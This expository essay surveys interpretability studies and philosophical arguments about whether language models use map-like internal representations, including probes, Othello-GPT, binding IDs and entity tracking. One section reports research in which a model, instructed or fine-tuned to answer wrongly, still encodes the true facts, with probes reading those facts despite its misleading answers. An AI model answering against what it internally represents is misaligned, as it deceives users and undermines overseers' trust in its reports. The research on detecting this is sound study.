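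Many intervention experiments answer neither question. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages. When researchers set it to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the system exploits this direction. The experiment does show that the direction affects the output, but it changed only one vehicle, and a structural match consists of relations among several. A model could use the direction without using those relations, just as a person could use a map of Egypt only as a list of town names and do equally well if the towns were shuffled.

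### Why Sydney is useful

Williams proposes changing the two matches separately to find out which one a model uses. At a chosen layer, researchers would shift the vectors for countries and cities so that their arrangement fits the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely. In a second run, they would shift them to fit the statistics of how the names occur together. The change that helps the model more would indicate which match it relies on, and loosening that match should also do more harm than loosening the other.

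For France the two changes would be the same, since Paris is both the capital and the city that texts mention most often with France. Australia and Nigeria are more useful because texts probably mention them more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals, Canberra and Abuja.

Suppose that, in passages about such countries, a model gives the actual next word an average probability of 0.40. If tightening the match with the world raises this to 0.50, and tightening the match with word statistics raises it only to 0.43, the model relies more on the match with the world. The score for a model that has only been pretrained has to be the probability of the actual next word, because its training rewarded nothing else. If the model has also had post-training, Williams would score the truth of its answers instead.

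Even a pure text predictor could rely on a match with the world. Williams gives the example of a passage written in the style of someone who is bad at geography. A model might first work out the real capital and then use it to find a likely mistake.

The experiment can rule out only the word statistics that researchers choose as the rival explanation. "Sydney" may be the city named most often alongside "Australia", but most writers complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". Counts based on the whole phrase would mostly agree with the facts, so it would again be hard to tell a match with the facts from a match with the counts.

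### Adding a capital

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) examines how GPT2-Medium, a small early model, answers questions about capitals. Each layer has an attention step and then a feed-forward step, which processes each token's vector separately and adds another vector to it. The researchers asked for the capital of Poland and checked which word the model would have produced if it had stopped at each layer. At layer 18 the word was "Poland". The feed-forward step of layer 19 then added a vector that changed it to "Warsaw".

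They saved this added vector and inserted it while the model was reading the nonsense phrase "table mug free China" repeated. The model should have continued with "China", but the inserted vector made "Beijing" its top prediction.

Adding one vector can lead from many countries to their capitals only if each capital lies in about the same direction and at about the same distance from its country. If Poland is at (2, 1) and Warsaw is at (3, 4), the difference is (1, 3). Adding that to China at (5, 0) gives (6, 3), so the method works for China only if Beijing is near (6, 3).

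Inserting the vector often didn't work. Across 248 countries and territories, the right capital rose on average from about tenth place in the model's predictions to about third, and it came first in 21.3 percent of cases. For Armenia, the model produced Vienna. In about 37 percent of cases, the vector had no real effect. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model only weakly associated some countries with their capitals.

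This is some evidence of causal sensitivity, because the model moves from country to capital by a roughly constant step. Williams speculates that the model might also calculate this step from an example in the prompt, such as France and Paris, and then apply it to Poland, but the experiment didn't test that. It also provides little evidence about success relevance, because nobody varied how well the arrangement matched the world. The same method worked better for capitalising words, where the right answer came first in 53.5 percent of cases. Capitalisation is a matter of spelling, so this kind of mechanism can serve relations within text just as well as relations between countries and cities.

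### Moving a city

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, varied how well a model's internal state matched the world. They fitted a probe for latitude and longitude to GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They then altered the vector for a city's name in 80 small steps, moving the probe's estimate either towards the city's true location or away from it. After each change, the model had to name the city's country.

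Moving the estimates towards the truth raised accuracy by 0.0018, or about two extra correct answers in a thousand. Moving them away lowered accuracy by about 0.50, to nearly zero, which implies that the model started with only about half of its answers right. That casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' conjecture that better locations could hardly help because the model was already close to its best. If misplaced cities had caused many of the errors, correcting their locations should have fixed more of them.

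The large fall is also hard to interpret. Moving a vector towards the truth ends where the probe's estimate is correct, but moving it away has no end point and can push it far outside the range the model normally produces. The model might then answer almost any question badly.

In another, more informative test, they moved Tokyo's vector towards the location of Buenos Aires and used a separate classifier, fitted to the model's last layer, to predict the country. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change the classifier's answer. Damage alone would not produce such an orderly shift, but word associations might, since moving the vector towards Argentina may also move it towards the kind of regional vocabulary that Barenholtz found near place names. Williams therefore objects that the study had no rival match for comparison.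 He adds that it scored the next-word answers for truth, although the model had been trained only to predict text.

### Days and months on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models use the circles on which they arrange days and months. It used sums such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", which require the model to count forward and wrap round at the end of the week or year. The last row of the table gives the score expected from guessing.

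| Model | Days: correct out of 49 | Months: correct out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 also has the circles, but it does no better than guessing at the task. A model can therefore contain an orderly structure without being able to use it for a task it seems suited to.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues replaced a day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the vector to an average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. So these models do use the position on the circle to identify the day. But they may not use the order of the days, since seven points placed at random would also let a model distinguish them.

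Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the circle of days behaves more like a switch with seven positions. When they moved a vector steadily round the circle at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. They also tested whether the gaps represent times of day, using sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large move in a direction that separates "early" from "late" changed it by one to two hours. This is evidence against a continuous picture of time, but not against a picture of the order of the days, which needs only seven positions.

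The order of the months affects Llama's answers, though apparently not through the calendar circle. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) builds on work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that when the model is asked which month comes four months after June, it treats June as 6 and adds 4 to get 10, much as it does in ordinary addition. It uses circles on which numbers repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, so 3 and 13 share a position on the 10-step circle.

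Todd and colleagues then did something close to half of Williams's experiment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to place its vectors closer to their ideal positions on these number circles, without rewarding it for correct answers. Its accuracy on 1,074 month sums rose from 36.3 to 73.3 percent, compared with 71.9 percent after ordinary training on the answers.

This evidence that success depends on the match is weaker than it looks. When they copied only the improved positions into the original model, its accuracy was just 37.3 percent, so most of the gain must have come from other changes the training made. They also didn't test a rival match, which would be hard to find because texts and calendars put the months in the same order.

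### Counting the characters in a line

The best evidence that a language model uses relations between vectors comes from the task of predicting line breaks. Emails, source code and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict a break, a model has to compare the number of characters in the current line with the usual width and work out whether the next word will fit. It has to learn the lengths of tokens during training, because it receives each token only as an ID number.

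Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, decides when to break a line. They averaged the model's vectors for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that these averages lie along a twisting curve, most of which fits into six dimensions. Removing those dimensions seriously harmed the model's predictions only where a line break was due. In one prompt, the last line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. The researchers could change whether the model broke the line by swapping in the average vector for a different count.

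Certain attention heads compare the current character count with the line width. One of them rotates the curve for the count so that it lines up with the curve for the width, offset by a few characters. The dot product is then largest when the line is nearly full.

A simplified example shows why the curve matters. Suppose each character is a step of 6 degrees round a circle, and the head turns the current count forward by 30 degrees, or five characters. The lines are 50 characters wide:

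| Characters so far | Straight line: count × width | Circle: cosine after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 35 | 1,750 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 0.87 |
| 45 | 2,250 | 1 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 0.87 |

On the circle, the product peaks five characters before the edge, whereas on a straight line it keeps growing without indicating that the edge is near. If the lines were 40 characters wide, the same rotation would give a peak at 35. The real model combines several heads with different offsets, because one head alone responds in much the same way to 5 remaining characters as to 17.

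This meets Shea's demand for systematic sensitivity, since the same relation between count and width has the same effect whatever the two numbers are. It also largely satisfies success relevance, because a wrong count leads to a misplaced line break. But the model is representing line lengths, which are features of text. Bender and Koller's octopus could have learned to count the signals in a telegram without any contact with the islands.

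### A board that the network never saw

Researchers can test exploitation more thoroughly in small artificial worlds, where they know the true state at every step. The best-known case is the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and each new disc flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small network called Othello-GPT on 20 million randomly generated Othello games. It received only lists of moves, such as D3 followed by C5, with no board and no rules. Its top prediction was illegal about once in 10,000 moves. It did almost as well on games with an opening move that the researchers had left out of its training, so it had not simply memorised games.

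A nonlinear probe could read the state of the board from the network's activations, with errors on about 2 percent of squares. To find out whether the network used this board, the researchers altered the activations until the probe read one disc differently. They then compared the moves the network predicted with the legal moves on the board with that disc changed. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the alteration and 0.12 with it.

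They repeated the test with boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had never seen a game leading to such a board, so it was applying what it had learned about legal moves to a new arrangement of discs, not recalling which moves usually follow. This fits two of the conditions on picturing, because the elements can recombine as the discs can and can depict a position that is not the actual one.

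Earlier linear probes had misread about a fifth of the squares on this network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that those probes failed because they looked for black and white discs, while the network recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc's label therefore changes every turn. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were right more than 99 percent of the time, and adding a vector to the network's internal state could flip a disc in its representation of the board.

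A model may use an internal representation of the board without having a neat grasp of the rules of Othello. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) describes the network as working out the board from many separate rules, each covering a small area. This account concerns how the network builds the representation and doesn't weaken the evidence that the network uses it.

### A walker on a grid

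*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses an even simpler world. A walker takes 20 steps on a square grid, moving left, right, up or down at random, but it must finish at a set place. The network takes up to eight moves as input and predicts the next one. In one version the walker must return to its start, in another it must reach one of two end points, and in a third there are obstacles in its way.

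The best possible prediction depends only on the walker's position and number of steps. Small transformers, the type of network used in language models, learned to predict almost perfectly and calculated the position in their first attention step. They gave opposite moves opposite codes and averaged the codes. If right is (1, 0) and up is (0, 1), then the moves right, right, up average to (2/3, 1/3). Multiplying by three, the number of steps, gives the walker's position, (2, 1).

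Position and time together accounted for 86 to 99 percent of the variation in the vectors after this step. This is a much stronger result than a successful probe, which may pick out only a small part of a vector that mostly represents something else. Later layers then turned the position into a prediction suited to each version of the task.

The networks even preserved differences that the next prediction did not require. In the version with obstacles, the walker has the same options at three different points, yet the vectors for those points remained distinct.

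The study also trained 60 recurrent networks, an older design without attention. They predicted just as well, and probes could recover the walker's position from them, but it was mixed in with much other information. Perfect prediction in this world therefore requires a network to track position, but not to have a separate, tidy map.

### Good predictions from incoherent maps

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. By the usual standards, the transformers had learned the map, since they almost always gave legal turns and a probe could usually tell which junction they had reached.

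The researchers then checked whether the networks treated the same place consistently. Two routes that lead to the same junction and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, but networks trained on the shortest routes often allowed different ones. When the researchers drew the street map that best fitted a network's routes, it contained streets that do not exist, some of them passing over other streets. When they forced a detour at one turn in a hundred, the share of valid journeys fell from nearly all to about two-thirds.

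Networks trained on random routes did much better. Shortest routes never require recovering from a wrong turn, while random ones reach each junction from every direction. The poor maps therefore don't rule out that the networks used some match with Manhattan. They may have relied on many local matches that were good enough for the routes in their training.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, then trained it a little further to predict the forces acting on them. Newton's law gives the force from the masses and the distance, but the formula that best described the network's answers was a meaningless combination of terms that changed from one set of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned the shapes of orbits without the law that produces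 them. A match with the orbits can therefore explain its success at predicting positions, but a match with Newton's law cannot.

The same study looked again at Othello by training networks further on new tasks. The networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. The grid walkers' networks, by contrast, distinguished between places that allowed the same next moves. However, further training shows which information a network readily puts to new uses, while a probe or a reverse fit detects information that is present in the network.

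### From games to ordinary text

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the general claim that a system trained only to predict the next token could never learn to use a structured representation of the situation behind the tokens. The taxi networks show that such training doesn't guarantee a coherent representation. Neither result shows whether a model trained on ordinary text uses one.

The main obstacle is that Othello has no case like Sydney. The moves in a game together determine the board, so they can't be wrong in the way a report can. Matching the board is therefore the same as matching the deeper structure of the move lists, and the experiment that Williams proposes could not separate the two. Ordinary text contains errors and fiction, and it often leaves out facts that everyone knows, so a model can predict a lot of it without determining where a place is.

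A game network also has one small world to learn and millions of complete games to learn it from. A language model's training text covers geography in fragments, among thousands of other subjects. The taxi study suggests that the kind of data matters as well as the amount. People mostly write about places for a purpose, as taxis drive for a purpose, and few texts cover all the relations between one city and another.

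The Othello experiments suggest a better test for language models. Changing one disc in the model's internal board changed its predictions about the legality of several moves at once, in line with the rules. A comparable experiment would change Cairo's latitude to Oslo's inside a model, then ask about Cairo's winter daylight, its distance from Nairobi and the direction of a flight to Rome. If the model used a map, the answers should change together and fit the new position, even though no text describes a Cairo in the far north.

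## Whether a model represents facts or only features

A latitude probe is applied to one city at a time. The vector for "Cairo" carries information about both the city and its latitude, so the model needs nothing else to link the two. Linking is harder when a text describes several people and places. "Ann lives in Rome and Bo lives in Oslo" and "Ann lives in Oslo and Bo lives in Rome" describe different situations, but they mention the same people and cities, and a probe would find the same latitudes in both. If a model recorded only which items a text mentions, it would be in the same state after either sentence, and nothing in that state would indicate where Bo lives. Psychologists and computer scientists use "binding" to mean linking each property or relation to the right object.

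### Why a list is not a sentence

Philosophers call a similar difficulty about language the problem of the unity of the proposition. "Socrates is wise" is true or false, but "Socrates, wisdom" is only a list of two names. Adding a name for the link doesn't help, because "Ann, living in, Rome" is still a list, and so is "Ann, instantiation, living in, Rome". Each new name needs something to join it to the others, which leads to an endless regress named after the philosopher F. H. Bradley. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1903 that once analysis has taken a proposition apart, no list of its parts will restore it, and he admitted that he could not clearly explain why.

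Wittgenstein held that names are joined by their arrangement, so no further name is needed to join them. By the same reasoning, a network can't represent that Ann lives in Rome just by computing another vector for "lives in". The vectors for "Ann" and "Rome" have to stand in some relation to each other, and the network's processing has to respond to that relation.

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were unsuited to representing thoughts. *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* summarises their argument. Thought is productive (people can think any number of new thoughts) and systematic (anyone who can think that Ann loves Bo can also think that Bo loves Ann). Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by saying that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that the mind can recombine, and that networks mostly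 lacked such parts. A network that did have them, they added, would just be a new way of building an ordinary symbol-processing machine. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the argument showed a "lack of imagination", because formats unlike language might also allow recombination.

The first three picturing conditions make this dispute testable. A model that pictures where Ann and Bo live needs a separate vehicle for each person and each city. Pairing the vehicles differently must change what they represent, and any person's vehicle must be able to pair with any city's.

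### Decoding whole situations

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tried to read entire situations from two early language models, BART and T5. In one task, Alchemy, a text lists the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The other uses TextWorld, which generates text adventures with rooms, keys and chests. If a player takes a key from a chest that held nothing else, the chest is now empty, although the text never mentions this.

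The researchers first trained the models further on such texts. They then trained a probe to classify statements, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", as true, false or unknown. The probe received one vector for the statement and another for the words in the text that mention that beaker. The table gives the percentages for T5, alongside a baseline calculated as if nothing had changed since the start.

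| | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Whole situation right | 14.3 | 53.8 |
| Whole situation right, assuming no change | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Single entity or pair right | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| Single entity or pair right, assuming no change | 62.7 | 74.1 |

The probe scores higher than its rival in every row, and Li and colleagues also report that altering the vectors predictably changed the text the models then generated. But the Alchemy scores provide no evidence that T5 represented the beakers together. If the probe's errors on the seven beakers were independent, it would get all seven right about 14 percent of the time (0.755⁷ ≈ 0.14), which is almost exactly its score. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, add that Kim and Schuster later traced most of the reported accuracy to trivial cases.

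### Tags that pair people with places

A probe for whole situations doesn't show how a model links one item to another. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found a mechanism for this in the Llama and Pythia models. One of their texts places Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai capital, and then asks which city Bob lives in. Their hypothesis was that the model gives both members of a pair the same tag, which they call a binding ID, and adds it to each word's own vector:

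activation vector = vector for the word + vector for the tag

In an invented model with three numbers per vector, Ann and Bo might look like this:

| Word | Vector for the word | Vector for the tag | Activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (5, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (5, 1, 1) |
| Rome | (1, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 4, 1) |
| Bo | (5, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | (5, 3, 2) |
| Oslo | (2, 7, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | (2, 7, 2) |

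The model answers "Where does Bo live?" by matching Bo's tag to a city's tag, which gives Oslo. In a real model, the tags for people differ from those for places, and nothing separates a tag neatly from the rest of the vector.

Researchers see only the last column, so they have to infer the tags. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the first place's vector from the second's in many texts and averaged the results. The places vary from text to text, so their vectors cancel out on average, leaving the difference between the two tags. Here that difference is (0, 0, 1). Adding it to Rome's vector gives (1, 4, 2), and subtracting it from Oslo's gives (2, 7, 1). Rome now matches Bo and Oslo matches Ann, although the text is unchanged.

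The same exchange in a 30-billion-parameter Llama model had the predicted effect. The scores below show how often its answers agreed with the text, after correcting for its general preference for some answers.

| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Between the two places | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Between the two people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
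| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the most convincing, because a double exchange restores the original pairs. If the changes had merely damaged the vectors, two changes should have done more harm than one. Random vectors had almost no effect. Altering the model's information about word order, so that the two people seemed to have swapped places in the text, also made little difference, so the pairing didn't depend on which words were next to each other.

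These results meet the condition that arrangement carries content. They also suggest how a network can avoid Bradley's regress. The tag is an extra vector, but it doesn't name the relation of living somewhere, and it does nothing unless two words share it. A shared tag pairs Ann with Rome, much as matching shirts put two players on the same team, and the model uses the match when it answers.

Models also pair words in other ways. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three signals that help a model find an answer. The positional signal uses the pair's place in the order, the lexical signal uses the word paired with the answer, and the reflexive signal points to the answer itself.

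### Where the tags come from

Fodor and Pylyshyn would ask whether someone had to build symbols into the network. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". They used arbitrary tokens instead of real words, and the pairings were new in every sequence. They then swapped the binding IDs and counted how often the network gave the other answer.

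The exchange worked every time in both a transformer and a simpler network without attention. The training data mattered more than the network design. The exchange worked 23 percent of the time when the vocabulary had only five tokens, and 44 percent of the time when each token appeared only as a name or only as an attribute.

In a related experiment, Li and Webb trained networks to complete patterns such as ABA and ABB, with some tokens appearing only as A and others only as B. When all 100 tokens were restricted in this way, the networks did well on familiar roles but failed when the roles were reversed, much like someone who can think that Ann loves Bo but not that Bo loves Ann. With 10,000 tokens, the networks handled the reversed roles.

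So networks can acquire recombinable parts without anyone building them in, which counts against the claim that they are unsuited to such parts. But Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted to explain why systematic thinking is no accident, and in these networks it depends on the examples they happen to receive. A defender of networks can reply that a large body of ordinary text is extremely varied, so a language model is unlikely to lack the examples it needs.

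### Reading out statements

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used these tags to read statements such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy) from Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 with post-training. Each text gave two people a country, a job and a favourite food each, for six statements in total. The researchers used a set of probes to find names, countries, jobs and foods in the vectors, then assigned each country, job or food to the name whose tag matched it best.

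To find the part of the vectors that carries the tags, the researchers first moved both tags to their midpoint, so the model could only guess who lived where. They then looked for pairs of small changes, one to a name and one to a country, that together restored the right answers, and found that 50 dimensions out of 5,120 were enough.

They fitted the probes only on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories based on the same facts and on Spanish translations of the stories. They measured how often the probes got all six statements right, and how much the probes' statements overlapped with the true ones. The overlap is the number of statements in both sets divided by the number in either, so a probe that gets one food wrong and the other five statements right scores 5/7, or 0.71.

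| Texts | All six right: probes | All six right: asking the model | Overlap: probes | Overlap: asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| English stories | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The results were more striking when the model's answers departed from the text. When the researchers put "Always answer the opposite" before the templates, the model's answers were all correct for only 7 percent of texts, but the probes got all six statements right for 98 percent. The researchers also trained a copy of the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. Its answers then had no overlap with the truth, while the probes' outputs had an overlap of 0.68 but were all correct for only 9 percent of texts.

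Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent a text faithfully and then answer unfaithfully. Their first result supports this less than it seems to, because a model told to give the opposite of the right answer has to work out the right answer first. Their second result is more informative, because the model might have learned to misread Spanish, but apparently it mostly learned to give wrong answers about Spanish text it had read correctly.

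In a third test, the model read texts that mention a male nurse and a female chief executive, then answered questions about their genders. Its answers leaned towards the stereotypes, and so did the tags, though less strongly, so the bias affected how the model paired the words as well as how it answered. The third picturing condition requires the elements to recombine as freely as the objects can, but here some pairs formed more readily than others.

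The task also lets the probes infer "lives in" from the fact that Italy is a country, without reading the relation from the model. They would presumably treat "Carol has left Italy" the same way. A shared tag also can't show who loves whom, because "Ann loves Bo" and "Bo loves Ann" pair the same two people. To tell these sentences apart, a model must also mark each person's role, which Feng and colleagues leave to future research. With three people, their matching step did not clearly separate the second from the third.

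### When the situation changes

Drożdż and Heilbron wrote short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, and tested people and language models on where an object ended up. The 48 participants answered 75 to 79 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the format, and did worse as the stories involved more objects and places. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters, very small by current standards, did about as well as people. Two models with about 70 billion parameters made almost no mistakes, however complicated the story. The models still did well when made-up words replaced the names of the objects, so they weren't relying on which objects usually go in which places.

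A model could succeed at this in two ways. It could keep a running picture, like a chess player who moves the pieces as someone reads out the moves. Or it could keep only the list of moves and work out where a piece is when someone asks.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found evidence for the second. Their texts list the contents of seven boxes, describe objects being put in, taken out or moved, and end with words such as "Box 1 contains the". At that final "the", probes on CodeLlama-13B detected whether an object was in Box 1 with nearly 0.9 accuracy, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The model seems to have gathered the relevant facts in parallel once it was clear which box mattered. It didn't work through the changes one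 by one from layer to layer.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, traced how models handle a swap. Suppose Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, with the tags 0, 1 and 2. The text then has someone swap the contents of R and S, and asks what R contains. With a running picture, the model would pair R with the sock as soon as it read about the swap. In Gemma 2 9B, the evidence instead fits these steps:

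1. The model leaves the rabbit, the sock and the toy with their original tags.
2. When the question mentions Box R, it uses the swap to replace R's tag, 0, with S's tag, 1.
3. It finds the object with tag 1 at the place where the text first mentioned it, and answers "sock".

Just 38 of the model's 672 attention heads were enough for an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the whole model and 0.34 for random sets of 38. When Oh and Demberg copied the attention pattern of one group of these heads from a text with the boxes in a different order, the model shifted towards the object at the corresponding place in the original text. The heads seem to encode the object's position in the text rather than the object itself.

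The design of most current language models partly explains this. Each token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it. *What Do Language Models Model?* (Klein, 2025) calls this property substring invariance. Text that comes after "rabbit" can't change that word's vectors, so the model would have to build any updated picture in the vectors for later words. BART and T5 don't have this restriction when they read a text, so Li and colleagues could look for a beaker's final contents in the vectors for its first description.

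A probe can easily make it seem that a model keeps a running picture of a situation when it doesn't. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, fitted an elaborate decoder to vectors from Qwen2.5-7B, taken after each sentence of stories about people carrying objects between rooms. The decoder gave the right location for 98.1 percent of objects. It did just as well (98.5 percent) when given only vectors for the words of the current sentence, taken before the language model had processed them. The decoder had its own memory from sentence to sentence and a rule that objects move with whoever holds them, so it could keep track of the story by itself.

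### What a model pictures before anyone asks

If this is right, then for a time after the swap no arrangement inside the model depicts the sock in Box R. The model has a picture of how things were at the start and a record of what changed, and it combines them only for the box in the question. A court could work the same way by keeping a transcript of the evidence and setting up the toys only when a juror asks where someone stood. It could still produce pictures of the accident, but it would not have a picture of the whole street at any one time.

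Whether a model represents facts or only features also affects its mistakes. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama handles "Remove the hat from Box 0" by marking the hat as removed, largely regardless of the box. This works as long as each object is in only one box. They predicted that it would fail if the instruction was to remove the hat from Box 0 when the hat was in Box 3. CodeLlama wrongly left the hat out of Box 3's contents in 84 percent of such cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 49 percent. Erasing the mark corrected about two-thirds of CodeLlama's errors. The model had recorded something closer to "the hat is gone" than to "the hat is gone from Box 0", losing the relation between the hat and the box.

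Othello-GPT, by contrast, tracks the whole board. The task may explain the difference. Legal moves depend on many squares at every turn, while a story about boxes rarely requires knowing what is in all of them at once. Tang and colleagues suggest that naming the objects outright also leaves models with less need to update a picture as they read. Their experiments required an immediate answer, but models track objects better when they first write out their reasoning, and they can keep a running record in that text.

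### Is predication a kind of map?

Suppose a model does pair Ann with Rome when asked. Whether the pair is a picture depends on how one understands predication, ascribing a property or relation to something, as "is round" does in "that orange is round". Shea argues in his 2024 book *Concepts at the Interface* that predication is not structural representation. He defines a structural representation as one in which a relation between the vehicles represents a relation between the things they represent. In predication, the represented relation would have to be the one between an object and a property it has, and Shea thinks that treating this as a further relation leads to Bradley's regress.

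In *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, Heemskerk and Piccinini reply that the regress is a problem about properties that arises whatever the mind does. Whatever relation an orange has to its roundness, joining "that orange" to "is round" can match that relation, and the sentence is true if and only if the orange is round. They add that on a common, weaker definition, the relation between the vehicles only has to mirror a relation in the world, not represent it.

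Shea's other argument is that predication is far more general than a map. On a contour map, closely spaced lines mean steep ground, so their spacing can't also stand for something unrelated, whereas joining a subject to a predicate can express almost anything. Heemskerk and Piccinini accept the difference but regard it as one of degree. For example, almost anything can be above something else, but a thing can be inside another only if it fits. They place predication at the permissive end of the same range.

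Binding IDs seem to belong at that end too, since the same tags pair people with countries, jobs and foods. This flexibility also allows combinations that may be impossible in the world, as Wittgenstein's sentences about colours do. The courtroom doll can stand in only one place at a time, but nothing in the binding mechanism, as Feng and Steinhardt describe it, would stop Rome and Oslo from both carrying Ann's tag. Heemskerk and Piccinini can still call this structural representation, but the structure contributes less to the representation than it does in a map.

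### Complex structures in a simple format

Klein accepts that language models represent complicated structures but denies that the representations themselves have those structures. A photograph of a family tree shows who is descended from whom, but it offers no way to add a cousin and have all the relationships update. For Klein, a format consists of the operations it supports and what those operations leave unchanged. A list has a fixed order that a set lacks, and trees and graphs have more structure than either. Klein takes cognitive science to have shown that human language requires a format of this richer kind.

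Klein argues that a transformer has at most a list. Attention by itself ignores word order, which is why designers add information about position to each token's vector. Each word can draw only on earlier words, which gives the vectors an order but makes richer structures hard to build. Klein contrasts "To fish, you need a rod", where "fish" is a verb, with "To fish, you are a giant", where it is a noun. Only the later words settle which it is, and the model can't go back and change the vector for "fish". A later vector could in principle carry the whole structure so far, but Klein sees no obvious way for a transformer to do this. He presents the argument in a draft that he is not entirely happy with, though he stands by its general conclusion. Sprevak and Fallon attribute a similar view to his more recent paper.

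The experiments on boxes support part of this, because the models did not change earlier vectors and did not seem to collect the whole situation in a later one. But tags pair Ann with Rome wherever the two words appear, whereas a list relates its members only by their order. Klein could answer that a tag, like information about position, is part of what a vector contains, not part of the format. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, counts any variation that the system's operations respond to as format. The pairing belongs to the format by that test, because Oh and Demberg found that changing a binding ID redirected the model's attention to a different object.

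A format of pairs has more structure than a list but much less than a tree. It may be enough for "Ann lives in Rome", since a picture needs only as much structure as the state of affairs it depicts. But "Ann told Bo that Cy lives in Oslo" requires one pairing inside another, and the experiments with people, countries and boxes don't show whether a model can represent that with tags alone.

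## What the states are about and when they are wrong

A photograph of one identical twin looks just as much like the other, but it is a photograph only of the twin who stood in front of the camera. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) use this example in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* to show why some theories of representation appeal to causes. Causes might also determine what a language model's states are about. The octopus's layout fitted two islands equally well, but it might represent only the island that the messages came from.

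Causes are therefore a natural candidate for meeting the fifth picturing condition, that something must fix what each element stands for. But they raise a problem for the fourth, that a picture can depict something that is not the case. If a state is about whatever causes it, it is hard to see how it could ever be wrong.

### The frog and the bee

Flies usually cause the brain state that makes a frog snap, but occasionally a bee causes it. The frog then seems to have mistaken a bee for a fly. As Millière and Buckner explain, a simple causal theory, on which a state is about whatever causes it, can't account for this mistake. Both flies and bees cause the state, so the theory implies that it is about flies-or-bees. A bee is a fly-or-bee, so the frog has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is an "or" statement.

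Measuring the connection more exactly doesn't help. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a standard measure called mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

information that state R carries about z = H(z) − H(z given R)

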